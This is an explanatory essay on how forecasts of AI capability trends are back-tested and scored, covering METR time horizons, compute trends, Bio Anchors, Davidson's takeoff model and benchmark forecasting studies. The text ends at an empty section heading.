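# Back-testing and model disagreement in forecasts of AI capability trends

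## How a forecast of AI capability is tested against the past

A forecast of AI capability estimates what AI systems will be able to do at a later date. Most quantitative forecasts start from a record of what past models could do. The forecaster fits a curve to that record, or models the causes behind it (more computing power, better training methods), and projects the result forward. Forecasts are of practical use because safeguards take time to prepare, and many AI developers have committed to basing theirs on measured capabilities, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

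A forecast for 2030 can't be checked before 2030, but forecasters can check how the same method would have done in the past. They usually do this with a back-test, in which they fit the model only to data up to some past date and then score its predictions against later results that are already known. Back-testing is awkward in AI because the record is short, the tests used to measure capability keep changing, and quite different curves can fit the same few points.

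### Benchmark scores and the time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. *AI Measurement Science* points out that such an average gives little idea of why a model succeeds or how far its ability extends beyond the test. A more basic problem for forecasters is that the score cannot rise above 100%. Frontier models (those among the most capable at their release) now reach the top of a new benchmark quickly. Researchers then write a harder one, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones, so forecasters have no continuous series of scores for plotting a long trend, as the blog Second Thoughts explains in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

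The research institute Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by comparing models tested on several of them. A model scores higher for doing well on harder benchmarks, and Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The other way comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, which is 50% unless another is given. Kwa and colleagues put together 170 software and research tasks, some of which take a person a second or two and some many hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times on each, and fitted this curve to each model's successes and failures:

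p = sigmoid(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. It equals one half at zero, so the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task as long as its horizon.

If a model has a 50% horizon h of 60 minutes and β = 1, its predicted success rate on a 4-hour task is 20%, because log 60 − log 240 is −log 4, or about −1.39 in natural logarithms, and the sigmoid of that is 1/(1 + 4). An 80% success rate requires log h − log t to equal log 4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of 60 minutes, or 15 minutes. METR gives the general formula, h × (1/4)^(1/β), in its account of the method. With β = 0.5, the 80% horizon would drop to under 4 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons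 four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which implies a β of roughly 0.8 to 1.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is rather than how long an AI agent works on it. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

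### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

The measurement model converts test results into a capability score. The forecast also needs a growth curve, which is the assumed shape of capability over time.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of METR's estimates: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On a linear chart tall enough to show 12 hours, GPT-4 would be almost at the bottom, at 1/180 of the height. A logarithmic chart gives every doubling the same vertical distance, so the early models stay visible.

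On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line because its doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double, stays constant. An upward bend shows superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, and a bend towards the horizontal shows that the quantity is levelling off. Modest differences in doubling time have a large effect. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year, and one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 8.

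### Four checks on one invented series

Suppose that the best model of each year had the following time horizon. The figures are made up.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon (minutes) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 48 | 144 |

A straight line fitted to all six points on a logarithmic chart gives a doubling time of about ten months. Its R², a measure of goodness of fit, is 0.986 out of a possible 1, meaning that the line accounts for 98.6% of the variation. The fitting procedure chose the line for its closeness to these same points, so the high R² doesn't show whether the line would have held on points outside the fit, although a poor fit would have been a reason to drop it.

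A forecaster at the end of year 4 would have had four data points, with the value exactly doubling each year, and would have projected 32 minutes for year 5 and 64 for year 6. The outcomes were 48 and 144, so the second projection was too low by a factor of 2.25. This comparison is a back-test, and years 5 and 6 are its held-out data, which are observations left out of the fit and used only to test it.

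The result of a back-test can depend on the cut-off date, so forecasters repeat the test from successive cut-off dates. With a cut-off at year 3, the same method forecasts year 4 exactly. Its other one-year-ahead forecasts are too low, by a factor of 1.5 for year 5 and 1.6 for year 6, where it forecasts about 89 minutes. Misses in the same direction suggest that the underlying process has changed, though two misses are not many. Repeated back-tests show how well a method would have forecast a given distance ahead over one period of history. They are weak evidence of how well it forecasts further ahead, and weaker still of how well it would handle changes unlike any in the record.

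The held-out data also have to match the question being asked. To compare versions of its measurement model, METR held out whole families of similar tasks, because fitting the model to some tasks in a family would make the others too easy to predict. This is a good test of how the measurement model will do on new tasks, but it doesn't test predictions about next year's AI models.

A hindcast is a looser test, because the modeller has already seen the results. In year 6, a modeller looks back and builds a causal model in which horizons doubled each year until a new training method arrived after year 4, and have tripled each year since. A date like this, when the process behind a trend changes and earlier data no longer describe it, is called a structural break. When run from year 1, the model reproduces all six points exactly. This is some evidence for the model, because a causal model that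 cannot reproduce the past is probably flawed. But the modeller put the break at year 4 after seeing years 5 and 6, so the match does not show that anyone could have predicted those two years.

The remaining check is the dated forecast, which is published before the outcome and scored afterwards. Our modeller predicts in year 6 that the horizon in year 7 will be 432 minutes. The outcome cannot have influenced the prediction, so dated forecasts are the strongest evidence. They are also slow, and each gives only one result. If the horizon does reach 432 minutes, that favours tripling over doubling but does not show that the training method caused the faster growth.

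Testing a forecast also requires a way to measure the outcome. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has "getting harder to measure" in its full title. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks far longer than the old ones. If a forecast was made under the old suite and is scored under the new one, the result depends partly on whether the two suites agree.

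### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the curve

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in a model, assuming the model's form is correct. For the single straight line fitted to the invented series, standard regression formulas give a 95% interval of about 8.5 to 12 months for the doubling time. Extending the line to year 10 gives a horizon of 56 hours, with a 95% range of 18 to 169 hours.

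Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model, such as which curve or which causes it contains. Two other curves can be drawn through the same six points. One is the broken line from the hindcast, with doubling up to year 4 and tripling afterwards. The other is a superexponential, which bends smoothly upwards the whole way and misses no point by more than about 11%.

| Curve | Year 7 | Year 10 |
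|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 4.4 hours | 56 hours |
| Break at year 4 | 7.2 hours | 194 hours |
| Smooth upward bend | 8.1 hours | 722 hours |

Both of the other year-10 forecasts fall outside the straight line's 95% range. That range covers uncertainty about the slope and scatter around the line, but not uncertainty about whether the trend is straight. A forecaster who publishes only the range will look far more certain than the six data points justify.

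Another year of data would do little to distinguish the two bent curves. They differ by 13% in year 7, and real measurements are much less precise than that. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The curves' forecasts for year 10, however, differ by a factor of almost four.

Curves that level off are even harder to estimate. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. METR gives this as one reason for not fitting such a curve. The measurement model is also a structural choice, since fitting a curve other than the sigmoid to the same test runs can give a different time horizon.

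### How the outcome leaks into a back-test

A forecaster can fit a model only to early data and still use later knowledge. For example, a back-test of the time horizon with a 2021 cut-off would rely on a two-second horizon for GPT-2, a figure nobody had in 2021. Kwa and colleagues got it from 66 very short tasks, which they wrote years later to score models from before 2023. By then they knew what those models' successors could do. They could also no longer access the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so they ran stand-ins that OpenAI advertised as equivalent and plotted the results at the original release dates. None of this is improper, but the early points are reconstructions made with later knowledge.

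Benchmark makers can also shape the result more directly through the problems they choose. Kwa and colleagues mention HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers selected problems that the best language models of the time tended to get wrong. Those models score badly by construction, so any later rise starts from a score that is low partly because of the selection.

Scores also change after publication. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January 2026, it did not re-estimate the models from before 2023, so growth rates over the whole period are not directly comparable between the old suite and the new. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its measurement model, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. This altered the slope of the trend line as well as its level. Epoch AI estimates the capability of every model and the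 difficulty of every benchmark together, from data that it updates periodically, so results for a new model can change the score of an old one. A strict back-test would use the figures as they stood at the cut-off date, but most people use the current figures because they are easier to get.

The hardest information to keep out of a back-test is the modeller's own knowledge of what happened. Someone who back-tests a method on 2019 to 2025 knows roughly how those years went, and that knowledge can guide the choice of growth curve, cut-off date and measure. Second Thoughts gives the example of somebody looking at benchmark charts in 2013, who might have estimated speech-recognition scores for 2015 but could not have anticipated that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. A back-test on reading comprehension that starts in 2016 therefore relies on hindsight in its choice of measure.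 Back-tests of the time horizon have the same problem, since METR proposed that measure only in 2025. Forecasters can reduce the influence of hindsight by fixing their rules before they look at the results, but only a forecast dated before the outcomes are known removes it.

### A record shorter than it looks

For the original time-horizon trend, Kwa and colleagues scored 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. Only seven of them date from 2024 or later, and METR says it has low confidence in a trend drawn from those seven alone.

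Even a count of twelve models overstates the evidence, because METR ran all of them on the same tasks. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for AI, it would overestimate every model's horizon, so the errors are "highly correlated between models", in the paper's words. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5 (an illustrative figure), twelve models would give an estimate of the general level of the horizon about as precise as one from 12/(1 + 11 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent models.

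An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's horizon. The error still shifts the date at which the line crosses a threshold, by about 23 months for a tenfold error if horizons double every seven months.

Errors in the human times for tasks leave the slope of the trend unchanged only if they are the same for short and long tasks, and there is reason to doubt that they are. Older models' horizons depend mostly on short tasks, and newer models' on long ones. In its January 2026 suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too high, the newest models look more capable than they are and the trend looks too steep. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin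 argues that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of people, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark. That seems too strong for the trend, unless the bias differs between short and long tasks, but his objection is a serious reason not to take any single horizon at face value.

The record is also short, covering about six years from 2019 to early 2025. A forecaster who needs two years of data for the first fit has room for two non-overlapping tests of forecasts two years ahead, or one test of a forecast four years ahead. Moving the cut-off month by month yields dozens of back-tests, but neighbouring ones share nearly all of their data and most of their errors.

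## 2018 to 2023: forecasts from computing power, and how they were later scored

Before METR proposed the time horizon, forecasters who wanted a long data series tracked an input, the amount of computation (compute) used to train a model. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Unlike a test score, compute has no ceiling of 100%, and outsiders can estimate it even for models that are many years old. But forecasters can't use a compute trend to predict when a capability will arrive without also estimating how much compute that capability needs.

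### The trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5x a year. It had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. If it had doubled every two years, the rate OpenAI gives for Moore's law, it would have grown sevenfold.

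The trend was based on 15 systems. OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate that compute, according to the chart caption reprinted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. These criteria leave plenty to judgement, and with so few points, one unusually large training run near the end can steepen the whole trend line.

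Money was a more obvious problem. Within two months, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. If a dollar buys 1.6x as much compute each year, which is at the high end of later estimates, spending has to grow 7.2x a year to keep compute on the trend. At that rate, the cost of a training run rises from $1 million to $19 billion in five years.

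Growth did turn out slower. *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) gives Epoch AI's later estimate as 4x to 5x a year. The GPT series allows a rough check using data that OpenAI did not have in 2018. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 100 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, released in mid-2020, or growth of 5.3x a year. At 11.5x a year, the increase would have been about 800-fold.

Samples with more systems give a doubling time of about six months for 2012 to 2022, or 4x a year, so OpenAI's choice of systems probably explains part of the gap. Growth may also have slowed after 2018. The two explanations are hard to separate because every sample depends on a judgment about which systems to include.

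### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report known as Bio Anchors. It uses computing power to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She started from GPT-3, which had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train, and projected how fast the largest training runs would grow, given what developers would pay and how quickly compute was getting cheaper. She also accounted for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. Multiplying the FLOP by the efficiency of the methods gives effective compute, so doubling both quadruples it.

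Next, Cotra needed to estimate how much compute transformative AI would require, which nobody knew how to measure. She made several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. One counts all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. Others start from a single human brain and estimate the compute needed to train a machine of similar power. That amount depends on how long a stretch of experience the machine needs for each lesson, so she calculated it for stretches ranging from seconds to years. She called the length of the stretch a horizon, but it describes how a model is trained, unlike METR's time horizon, which describes the tasks a finished model completes.

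She also had to guess how efficient a machine would be compared with a brain. According to a reader's comment that Scott Alexander reprinted on his blog, in *Open Thread 422*, she compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and estimated that the machine would be 2.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less efficient, give or take one.

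Finally, Cotra gave each anchor a weight according to how plausible she found it. The anchors shared 90% of the weight, and Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the other 10% covered the possibility that all of them were far too low. If anchor i has weight wᵢ and requirement Rᵢ, and E(y) is the effective compute available in year y, the chance that transformative AI is affordable by then is:

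P(y) = Σ wᵢ × Pr(Rᵢ ≤ E(y))

If an anchor with a weight of 30% gives a 50% chance that the compute available in 2045 will be enough, it adds 15 percentage points to the total probability for 2045. The total can never exceed 90%, however much compute is available, because 10% of the weight is not assigned to any anchor.

Cotra (2022) summarizes the result in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* as a chance of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She had called her numbers "very much in flux" when she announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*.

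### What the weights covered

The weights were an early way of reporting structural uncertainty. Each anchor is a different model of what a machine would need, and the final distribution includes the disagreement among them.

Weights chosen by judgement may not be trustworthy, and forecasters have since tried more formal methods. According to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, David Roodman's main criticism of the draft, which he reviewed in April 2020, was its "ecumenical" approach. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, defends the mixture of anchors because the highest and lowest cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the estimates.

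A reply, *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, argues that this offers little reassurance. Averaging works when several methods measure the same thing with independent errors, or when the forecaster understands the possibilities well enough to list them, but it doesn't help when the guesses have no connection to the answer. The essay's evidence is the evolutionary anchor, in which nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation. The reply seems right on this point. The cancelling that Alexander describes shows that the median was insensitive to the outer anchors, but it gives no reason to believe the middle one.

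Cotra treated the growth rates less carefully than the anchors, and they were also the first part of her forecast that anyone could check. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that she had used single fixed values for algorithmic progress and the halving time of compute prices, instead of distributions that change over time. Her forecast therefore included structural uncertainty about the compute required, but too little parameter uncertainty about growth.

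### What Davidson added

Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept the comparison between available and required compute, but let AI speed up its own development. In it, AI that can do part of researchers' work speeds up progress in hardware and software, which produces more capable AI. Investment also rises once enough people see what the technology could earn.

Davidson also replaced the single threshold with a range. His central estimate puts two orders of magnitude of effective compute between AI that can automate 1% of tasks and AI that can automate 20%, and four more between 20% and 100%. An outside reviewer, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, calls this gap the model's most important parameter. If the gap is narrow, full automation follows soon after the first large economic effects. Alexander explains in *Davidson on takeoff speeds* that, with Davidson's numbers, AI takes about three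 years to go from automating 20% of jobs to automating 100%.

Davidson counted a task as automatable if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year, and he weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. His best guess was that full automation would take 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and his model reached that point around 2040.

### How the growth rates turned out

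Crox's report card compares Davidson's growth rates with figures that Epoch AI published later. The first spending figure below comes from multiplying the three growth rates Crox lists: 19% a year for the share of world output spent on compute, 55% for the share of compute used in training, and 3% for world output.

| Growth per year | Davidson's assumption | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 1.9x | 2.5x |
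| Compute per dollar | very slow growth | 1.35x to 1.6x |
| Training compute | about 1.9x | 4x to 5x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3x |
| Effective compute | about 2.5x | about 12x |

Alexander uses Crox's work to score Cotra as well, with slightly different totals of 3.6x for training compute and 10.7x for effective compute. He also writes that the two forecasters expected 3.6x growth in effective compute. This looks like a slip, since 3.6x is his own figure for observed growth in training compute and Crox gives 2.5x for Davidson's assumption.

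Alexander judged that both forecasters came close on spending and price, and that their forecasts failed because they misjudged algorithmic progress. That explains only about half of the error in Davidson's model. Algorithmic progress was 2.3 times as fast each year as he had assumed, but training compute also grew at least twice as fast as he had assumed, because moderate errors in spending and price multiplied together. Both forecasters had also ignored the fact that training runs were getting longer.

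The algorithmic estimate is still the more instructive mistake, because Cotra explained how she reached it. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who took six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it matched AlexNet. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, and the requirement halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.7x improvement a year. Cotra suspected this rate was too fast for her purpose, because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow image benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody had built. She assumed about 1.3x a year instead, and admitted that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main component of her forecast.

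Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress differs roughly tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with most of the simple gains already made.

A rough calculation shows how far the error moved the forecast date. Alexander describes a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, which growth of 2.5x a year from 2020 would close in 30 years, in 2050. Using the paper's own 1.7x for algorithmic progress and Davidson's 1.9x for training compute, the date is 2044. Raising algorithmic progress to 3x brings it to 2036, and using Epoch's 12x for effective compute brings it to 2031. Cotra's downward adjustment therefore accounts for about six years, and the reliance on AlexNet for about eight more.

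The blogger nostalgebraist had pointed out this weakness before the data came in. He complained that an elaborate model can depend on one or two parameters, and noted how little work had gone into the algorithmic forecast. He mainly criticized the assumption that Moore's law would continue, but that assumption has mattered much less.

### Which correction moved the date most

Crox then replaced the old growth rates in Davidson's model with ones based on Epoch's figures, cut the compute required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, and ran the model.

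| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Alexander says that Crox got a date of 2030 (Crox's average over several scenarios) by putting Epoch's numbers into the model. But by Crox's own account, those numbers alone give late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from the lower requirement, which alone moves the date further than faster growth does. The two effects overlap, since a tenfold lower requirement brings the date forward by two and a half years if growth is 2.5x a year, but by only eleven months if it is 12x.

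The evidence for the lower requirement is much weaker than the evidence for faster growth. Crox estimated that late-2024 systems such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, with a central estimate of 2.5%. He put their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP, partly by inferring the models' size from the prices developers charged. He used Davidson's gap to work out how much more compute full automation would take. Nobody had measured the 2.5%, and the gap was one of the guesses in the model he was updating.

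Other assumptions about the same systems give very different dates. If the systems could automate 10% of research tasks and the gap is 4.5 orders of magnitude instead of six, full automation comes by the end of 2026. If they could automate 1% and the gap is eight orders, full automation requires 10^35 FLOP, and Crox's date is about 2035 or 2036 if growth also slows sharply.

### Why the requirement is so hard to check

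Forecasters can compare spending, prices and training compute with the record every year. Algorithmic progress is harder to check, because Epoch has to infer it from how well models perform for their compute. Crox mentions critics who think Epoch overestimates it by confusing cheaper ways to run existing models with better performance from new ones. Algorithmic progress may also not act as a simple multiplier. The transformer, the design behind current language models, beats older designs at large scale but does worse at small scale, so the size of the gain depends on scale. The 3x in the table is a much better estimate than 1.3x, but it also carries structural uncertainty.

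There is no yearly record of the compute requirement. If a model lacks the target capability, its effective compute was not enough, at least with the methods of the time, and this raises the lower limit on the requirement. Only a model that has the capability can reduce the upper limit. Davidson's range does allow an earlier test, since a forecaster could check how much compute 20% automation took, but estimating the requirement for 100% from that figure still depends on the assumed gap between the two.

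Alexander argues that METR's results rule out Cotra's shortest horizon, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But her horizon referred to how much experience a model needs for each lesson in training. A model that learned from short examples could still complete long tasks, so METR's figures don't settle which of her anchors was right.

The requirement can also change as methods do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, criticised Bio Anchors partly because he expected a new approach to make its calculations irrelevant. Alexander finds that no such shift had happened by early 2026. The reply to Alexander argues that models now gain a lot from using more compute when they answer, and that this is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. It cites as evidence that GPT-5 probably took less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier steps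 in the series had been about a hundredfold. Alexander thinks the change is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. But if part of the improvement now comes from compute used after training, the amount of training FLOP required is no longer fixed.

Later forecasters could keep the framework and still disagree about the date. According to the reply, the main change made by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the scenario AI 2027, was to discard the anchors and use his own estimates of the compute required.

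Cotra's median forecast of 2050 is still untested. Alexander calls it implausible because most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and the reply declares Cotra wrong and Yudkowsky right, but both judge her forecast by later forecasts. Her model gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as today's median forecast. If it arrives that soon, that will be strong evidence against her model, and forecasters will still have to work out how much of the error came from her estimate of the computing power required.

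## 2021 to early 2025: benchmark forecasts tested on later models

Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores can be checked much sooner than Cotra's forecast, which may take decades to resolve. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned benchmark forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other two cover video recognition and the recognition of images altered to fool the model. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

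| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The miss was larger on MATH, where the best score in 2021 had been 6.9%. The forecasters expected 52% in June 2025, but models reached about that level roughly three years earlier.

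The size of the MATH miss was partly luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model that its developers published on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous best was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The intervals deserve more criticism than the point forecast, because the forecasters gave very little probability to a jump of this size.

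The forecasters had little data. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the only MATH results at the time came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, tested without writing out their reasoning or taking the most common of several answers. The paper that introduced MATH found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that on current trends substantial progress would need better algorithms. Minerva used both techniques and had extra training on mathematical text. The paper was therefore right about the need for better algorithms, but a forecaster who extrapolated from model size alone would have missed the jump in accuracy.

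Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were bad at forecasting. The average payout was only about $20 per question, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a forecast could be. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded group, to forecast the MATH score for 2026 without that limit, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

For the second year, Steinhardt published his own forecasts, which did better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters were far off on MMLU again, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. His reasoning was less accurate than his numbers because he had forgotten that larger models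 would also train on more data. He notes that two results are a small sample.

A forecast's measured accuracy also depends on which scores count. Soon after the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code reached 84.3% on MATH, but the forecasting question excluded such tools because they turn some problems into simple searches.

### From training compute to a score

Other researchers tried to replace judgement with a formula. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen fitted a sigmoid from training compute to benchmark score. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, describe this approach with an equation that amounts to:

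score = sigmoid(a + b × log C)

C is the training compute, and the forecaster estimates a and b from existing models. Suppose a model trained with 10^22 FLOP scores 10% and one trained with 10^23 FLOP scores 20%. The odds of a correct answer have risen from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and the formula applies the same factor to each further tenfold increase in compute. It predicts 36% at 10^24 FLOP and 56% at 10^25, while a straight line through the two scores would give 30% and 40%. If the first model had scored 9% instead of 10%, the formula's prediction at 10^25 FLOP would be almost six points higher.

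The natural test is to fit the curve to smaller models and predict the performance of larger, held-out ones. An average over many tasks should be easier to predict than a single task, because some of the errors cancel. If 25 tasks had independent errors of equal size, the error in their average would be a fifth as large. But errors common to all the tasks don't cancel. For example, if newer models perform better with the same compute, every prediction for them is too low.

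This is a serious problem when the data come from many developers. Owen pooled models from different families (sets of models that one developer trains in much the same way at several sizes). Ruan and colleagues object that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Owen corrected for one such difference. Developers often train a small model on much more text than is optimal for its compute, because a small model is cheaper to run. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen's method replaces each model's compute with the smallest amount needed to train a model that predicts text equally well. This makes small and large models easier to compare, but it doesn't account for better data or training methods.

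### A capability score drawn from many benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues handled the differences between families by adding an intermediate step between compute and the score. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 language models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. This finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most, then the next such sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, the second put more weight on mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming.

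The forecast then has two equations, where S stands for a model's values on the three components:

S = θ × log C + ν

score = sigmoid(β × S + α)

θ and ν differ from family to family, but β and α are the same for all models. A family that uses its compute unusually well has higher values of S, and the second equation still applies to it. The forecaster can also skip the first equation and calculate S from a model's benchmark scores, which makes the method usable for models like GPT-4 whose training compute is secret.

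In the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models that used no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and used them to predict the scores of the other 30. They included tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, meaning small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. For two arithmetic tasks they lowered the compute limit, because the usual one left so many near-perfect scores in the fit that the prediction became trivial. The curves predicted where the scores would rise, with much smaller errors than curves based directly on compute. Some of the apparent suddenness probably came from looking at very few models, since a steep but smooth curve can look like a jump when there are only five points.

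They also predicted how well models would do as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They held out GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and only GPT-4 on another. The predictions were close, which is encouraging, but there were only three of them, covering two models.

In the strongest test, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and later checked them against 20 models that did not exist at the time. These models, collected by September, included Llama 3.1 405B, which was much larger than any model in the fit. They report that the predictions held up.

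The method needs a new model's scores on the ordinary benchmarks before it can predict results on the harder ones, so even this wasn't quite a forecast. A developer can use it to predict that a model with certain scores will probably do well as an agent, but not when such a model will exist. The main test had a similar limit because it divided the models by compute, not date, so the fit could include models newer than the ones being predicted.

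### Six methods on the same 38 models

Pimpale and colleagues, from the research programme MATS and Apollo Research, included dates in their forecasts. They compared six methods that predict benchmark scores from either training compute (with Owen's correction) or release date. One-step methods fit a sigmoid directly from this input to the benchmark score. Two-step methods first predict a general measure of capability, then convert it into a benchmark score. The researchers tried two such measures, the first component from Ruan and colleagues' analysis and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons.

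With two steps, the method from date to Elo to benchmark works as follows:

1. Pick out the models at the frontier, those that no earlier model beats on Elo, and fit a straight line to them: Elo = c × date + d.
2. Fit a sigmoid from Elo to benchmark score, using all the models.
3. Read the Elo for a future date off the line, and put it into the sigmoid.

The back-test split 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. Each method was fitted to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and finally to the first three to predict the fourth. The back-test covered six benchmarks, and only frontier models counted toward the errors. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points. This is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses get extra weight.

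| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The release date predicted well at the frontier because it reflects both growing compute and better methods, while compute reflects only the first. In a separate test on all the models, the date was the worst single predictor, with an error of 14.6 points against 10.2 for compute. Developers release small and large models in the same month, so the date is a poor guide to any one model.

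Pimpale and colleagues chose to predict Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, although using the first principal component in place of Elo had given a smaller error. Calculating that component requires scores on a whole set of benchmarks, which some frontier models lacked, whereas nearly all frontier models had an Elo rating. They ruled out methods that start from training compute because developers no longer publish it for most frontier models.

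The choice was reasonable, but the back-test gives it only limited support. The 1.3-point gap between the two best methods is probably too small to mean much, because the errors were calculated from few frontier models. The chosen method's error of 9.5 points is uncertain for the same reason. Starting from compute and using Elo gave the worst result of all. An Elo rating also depends on which other models are in the comparison, so a rating projected for 2026 has a clear meaning only relative to the models of early 2025. The six benchmarks in the back-test were mostly sets of questions, whereas the forecasts were for agents.

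### The forecasts for January 2026

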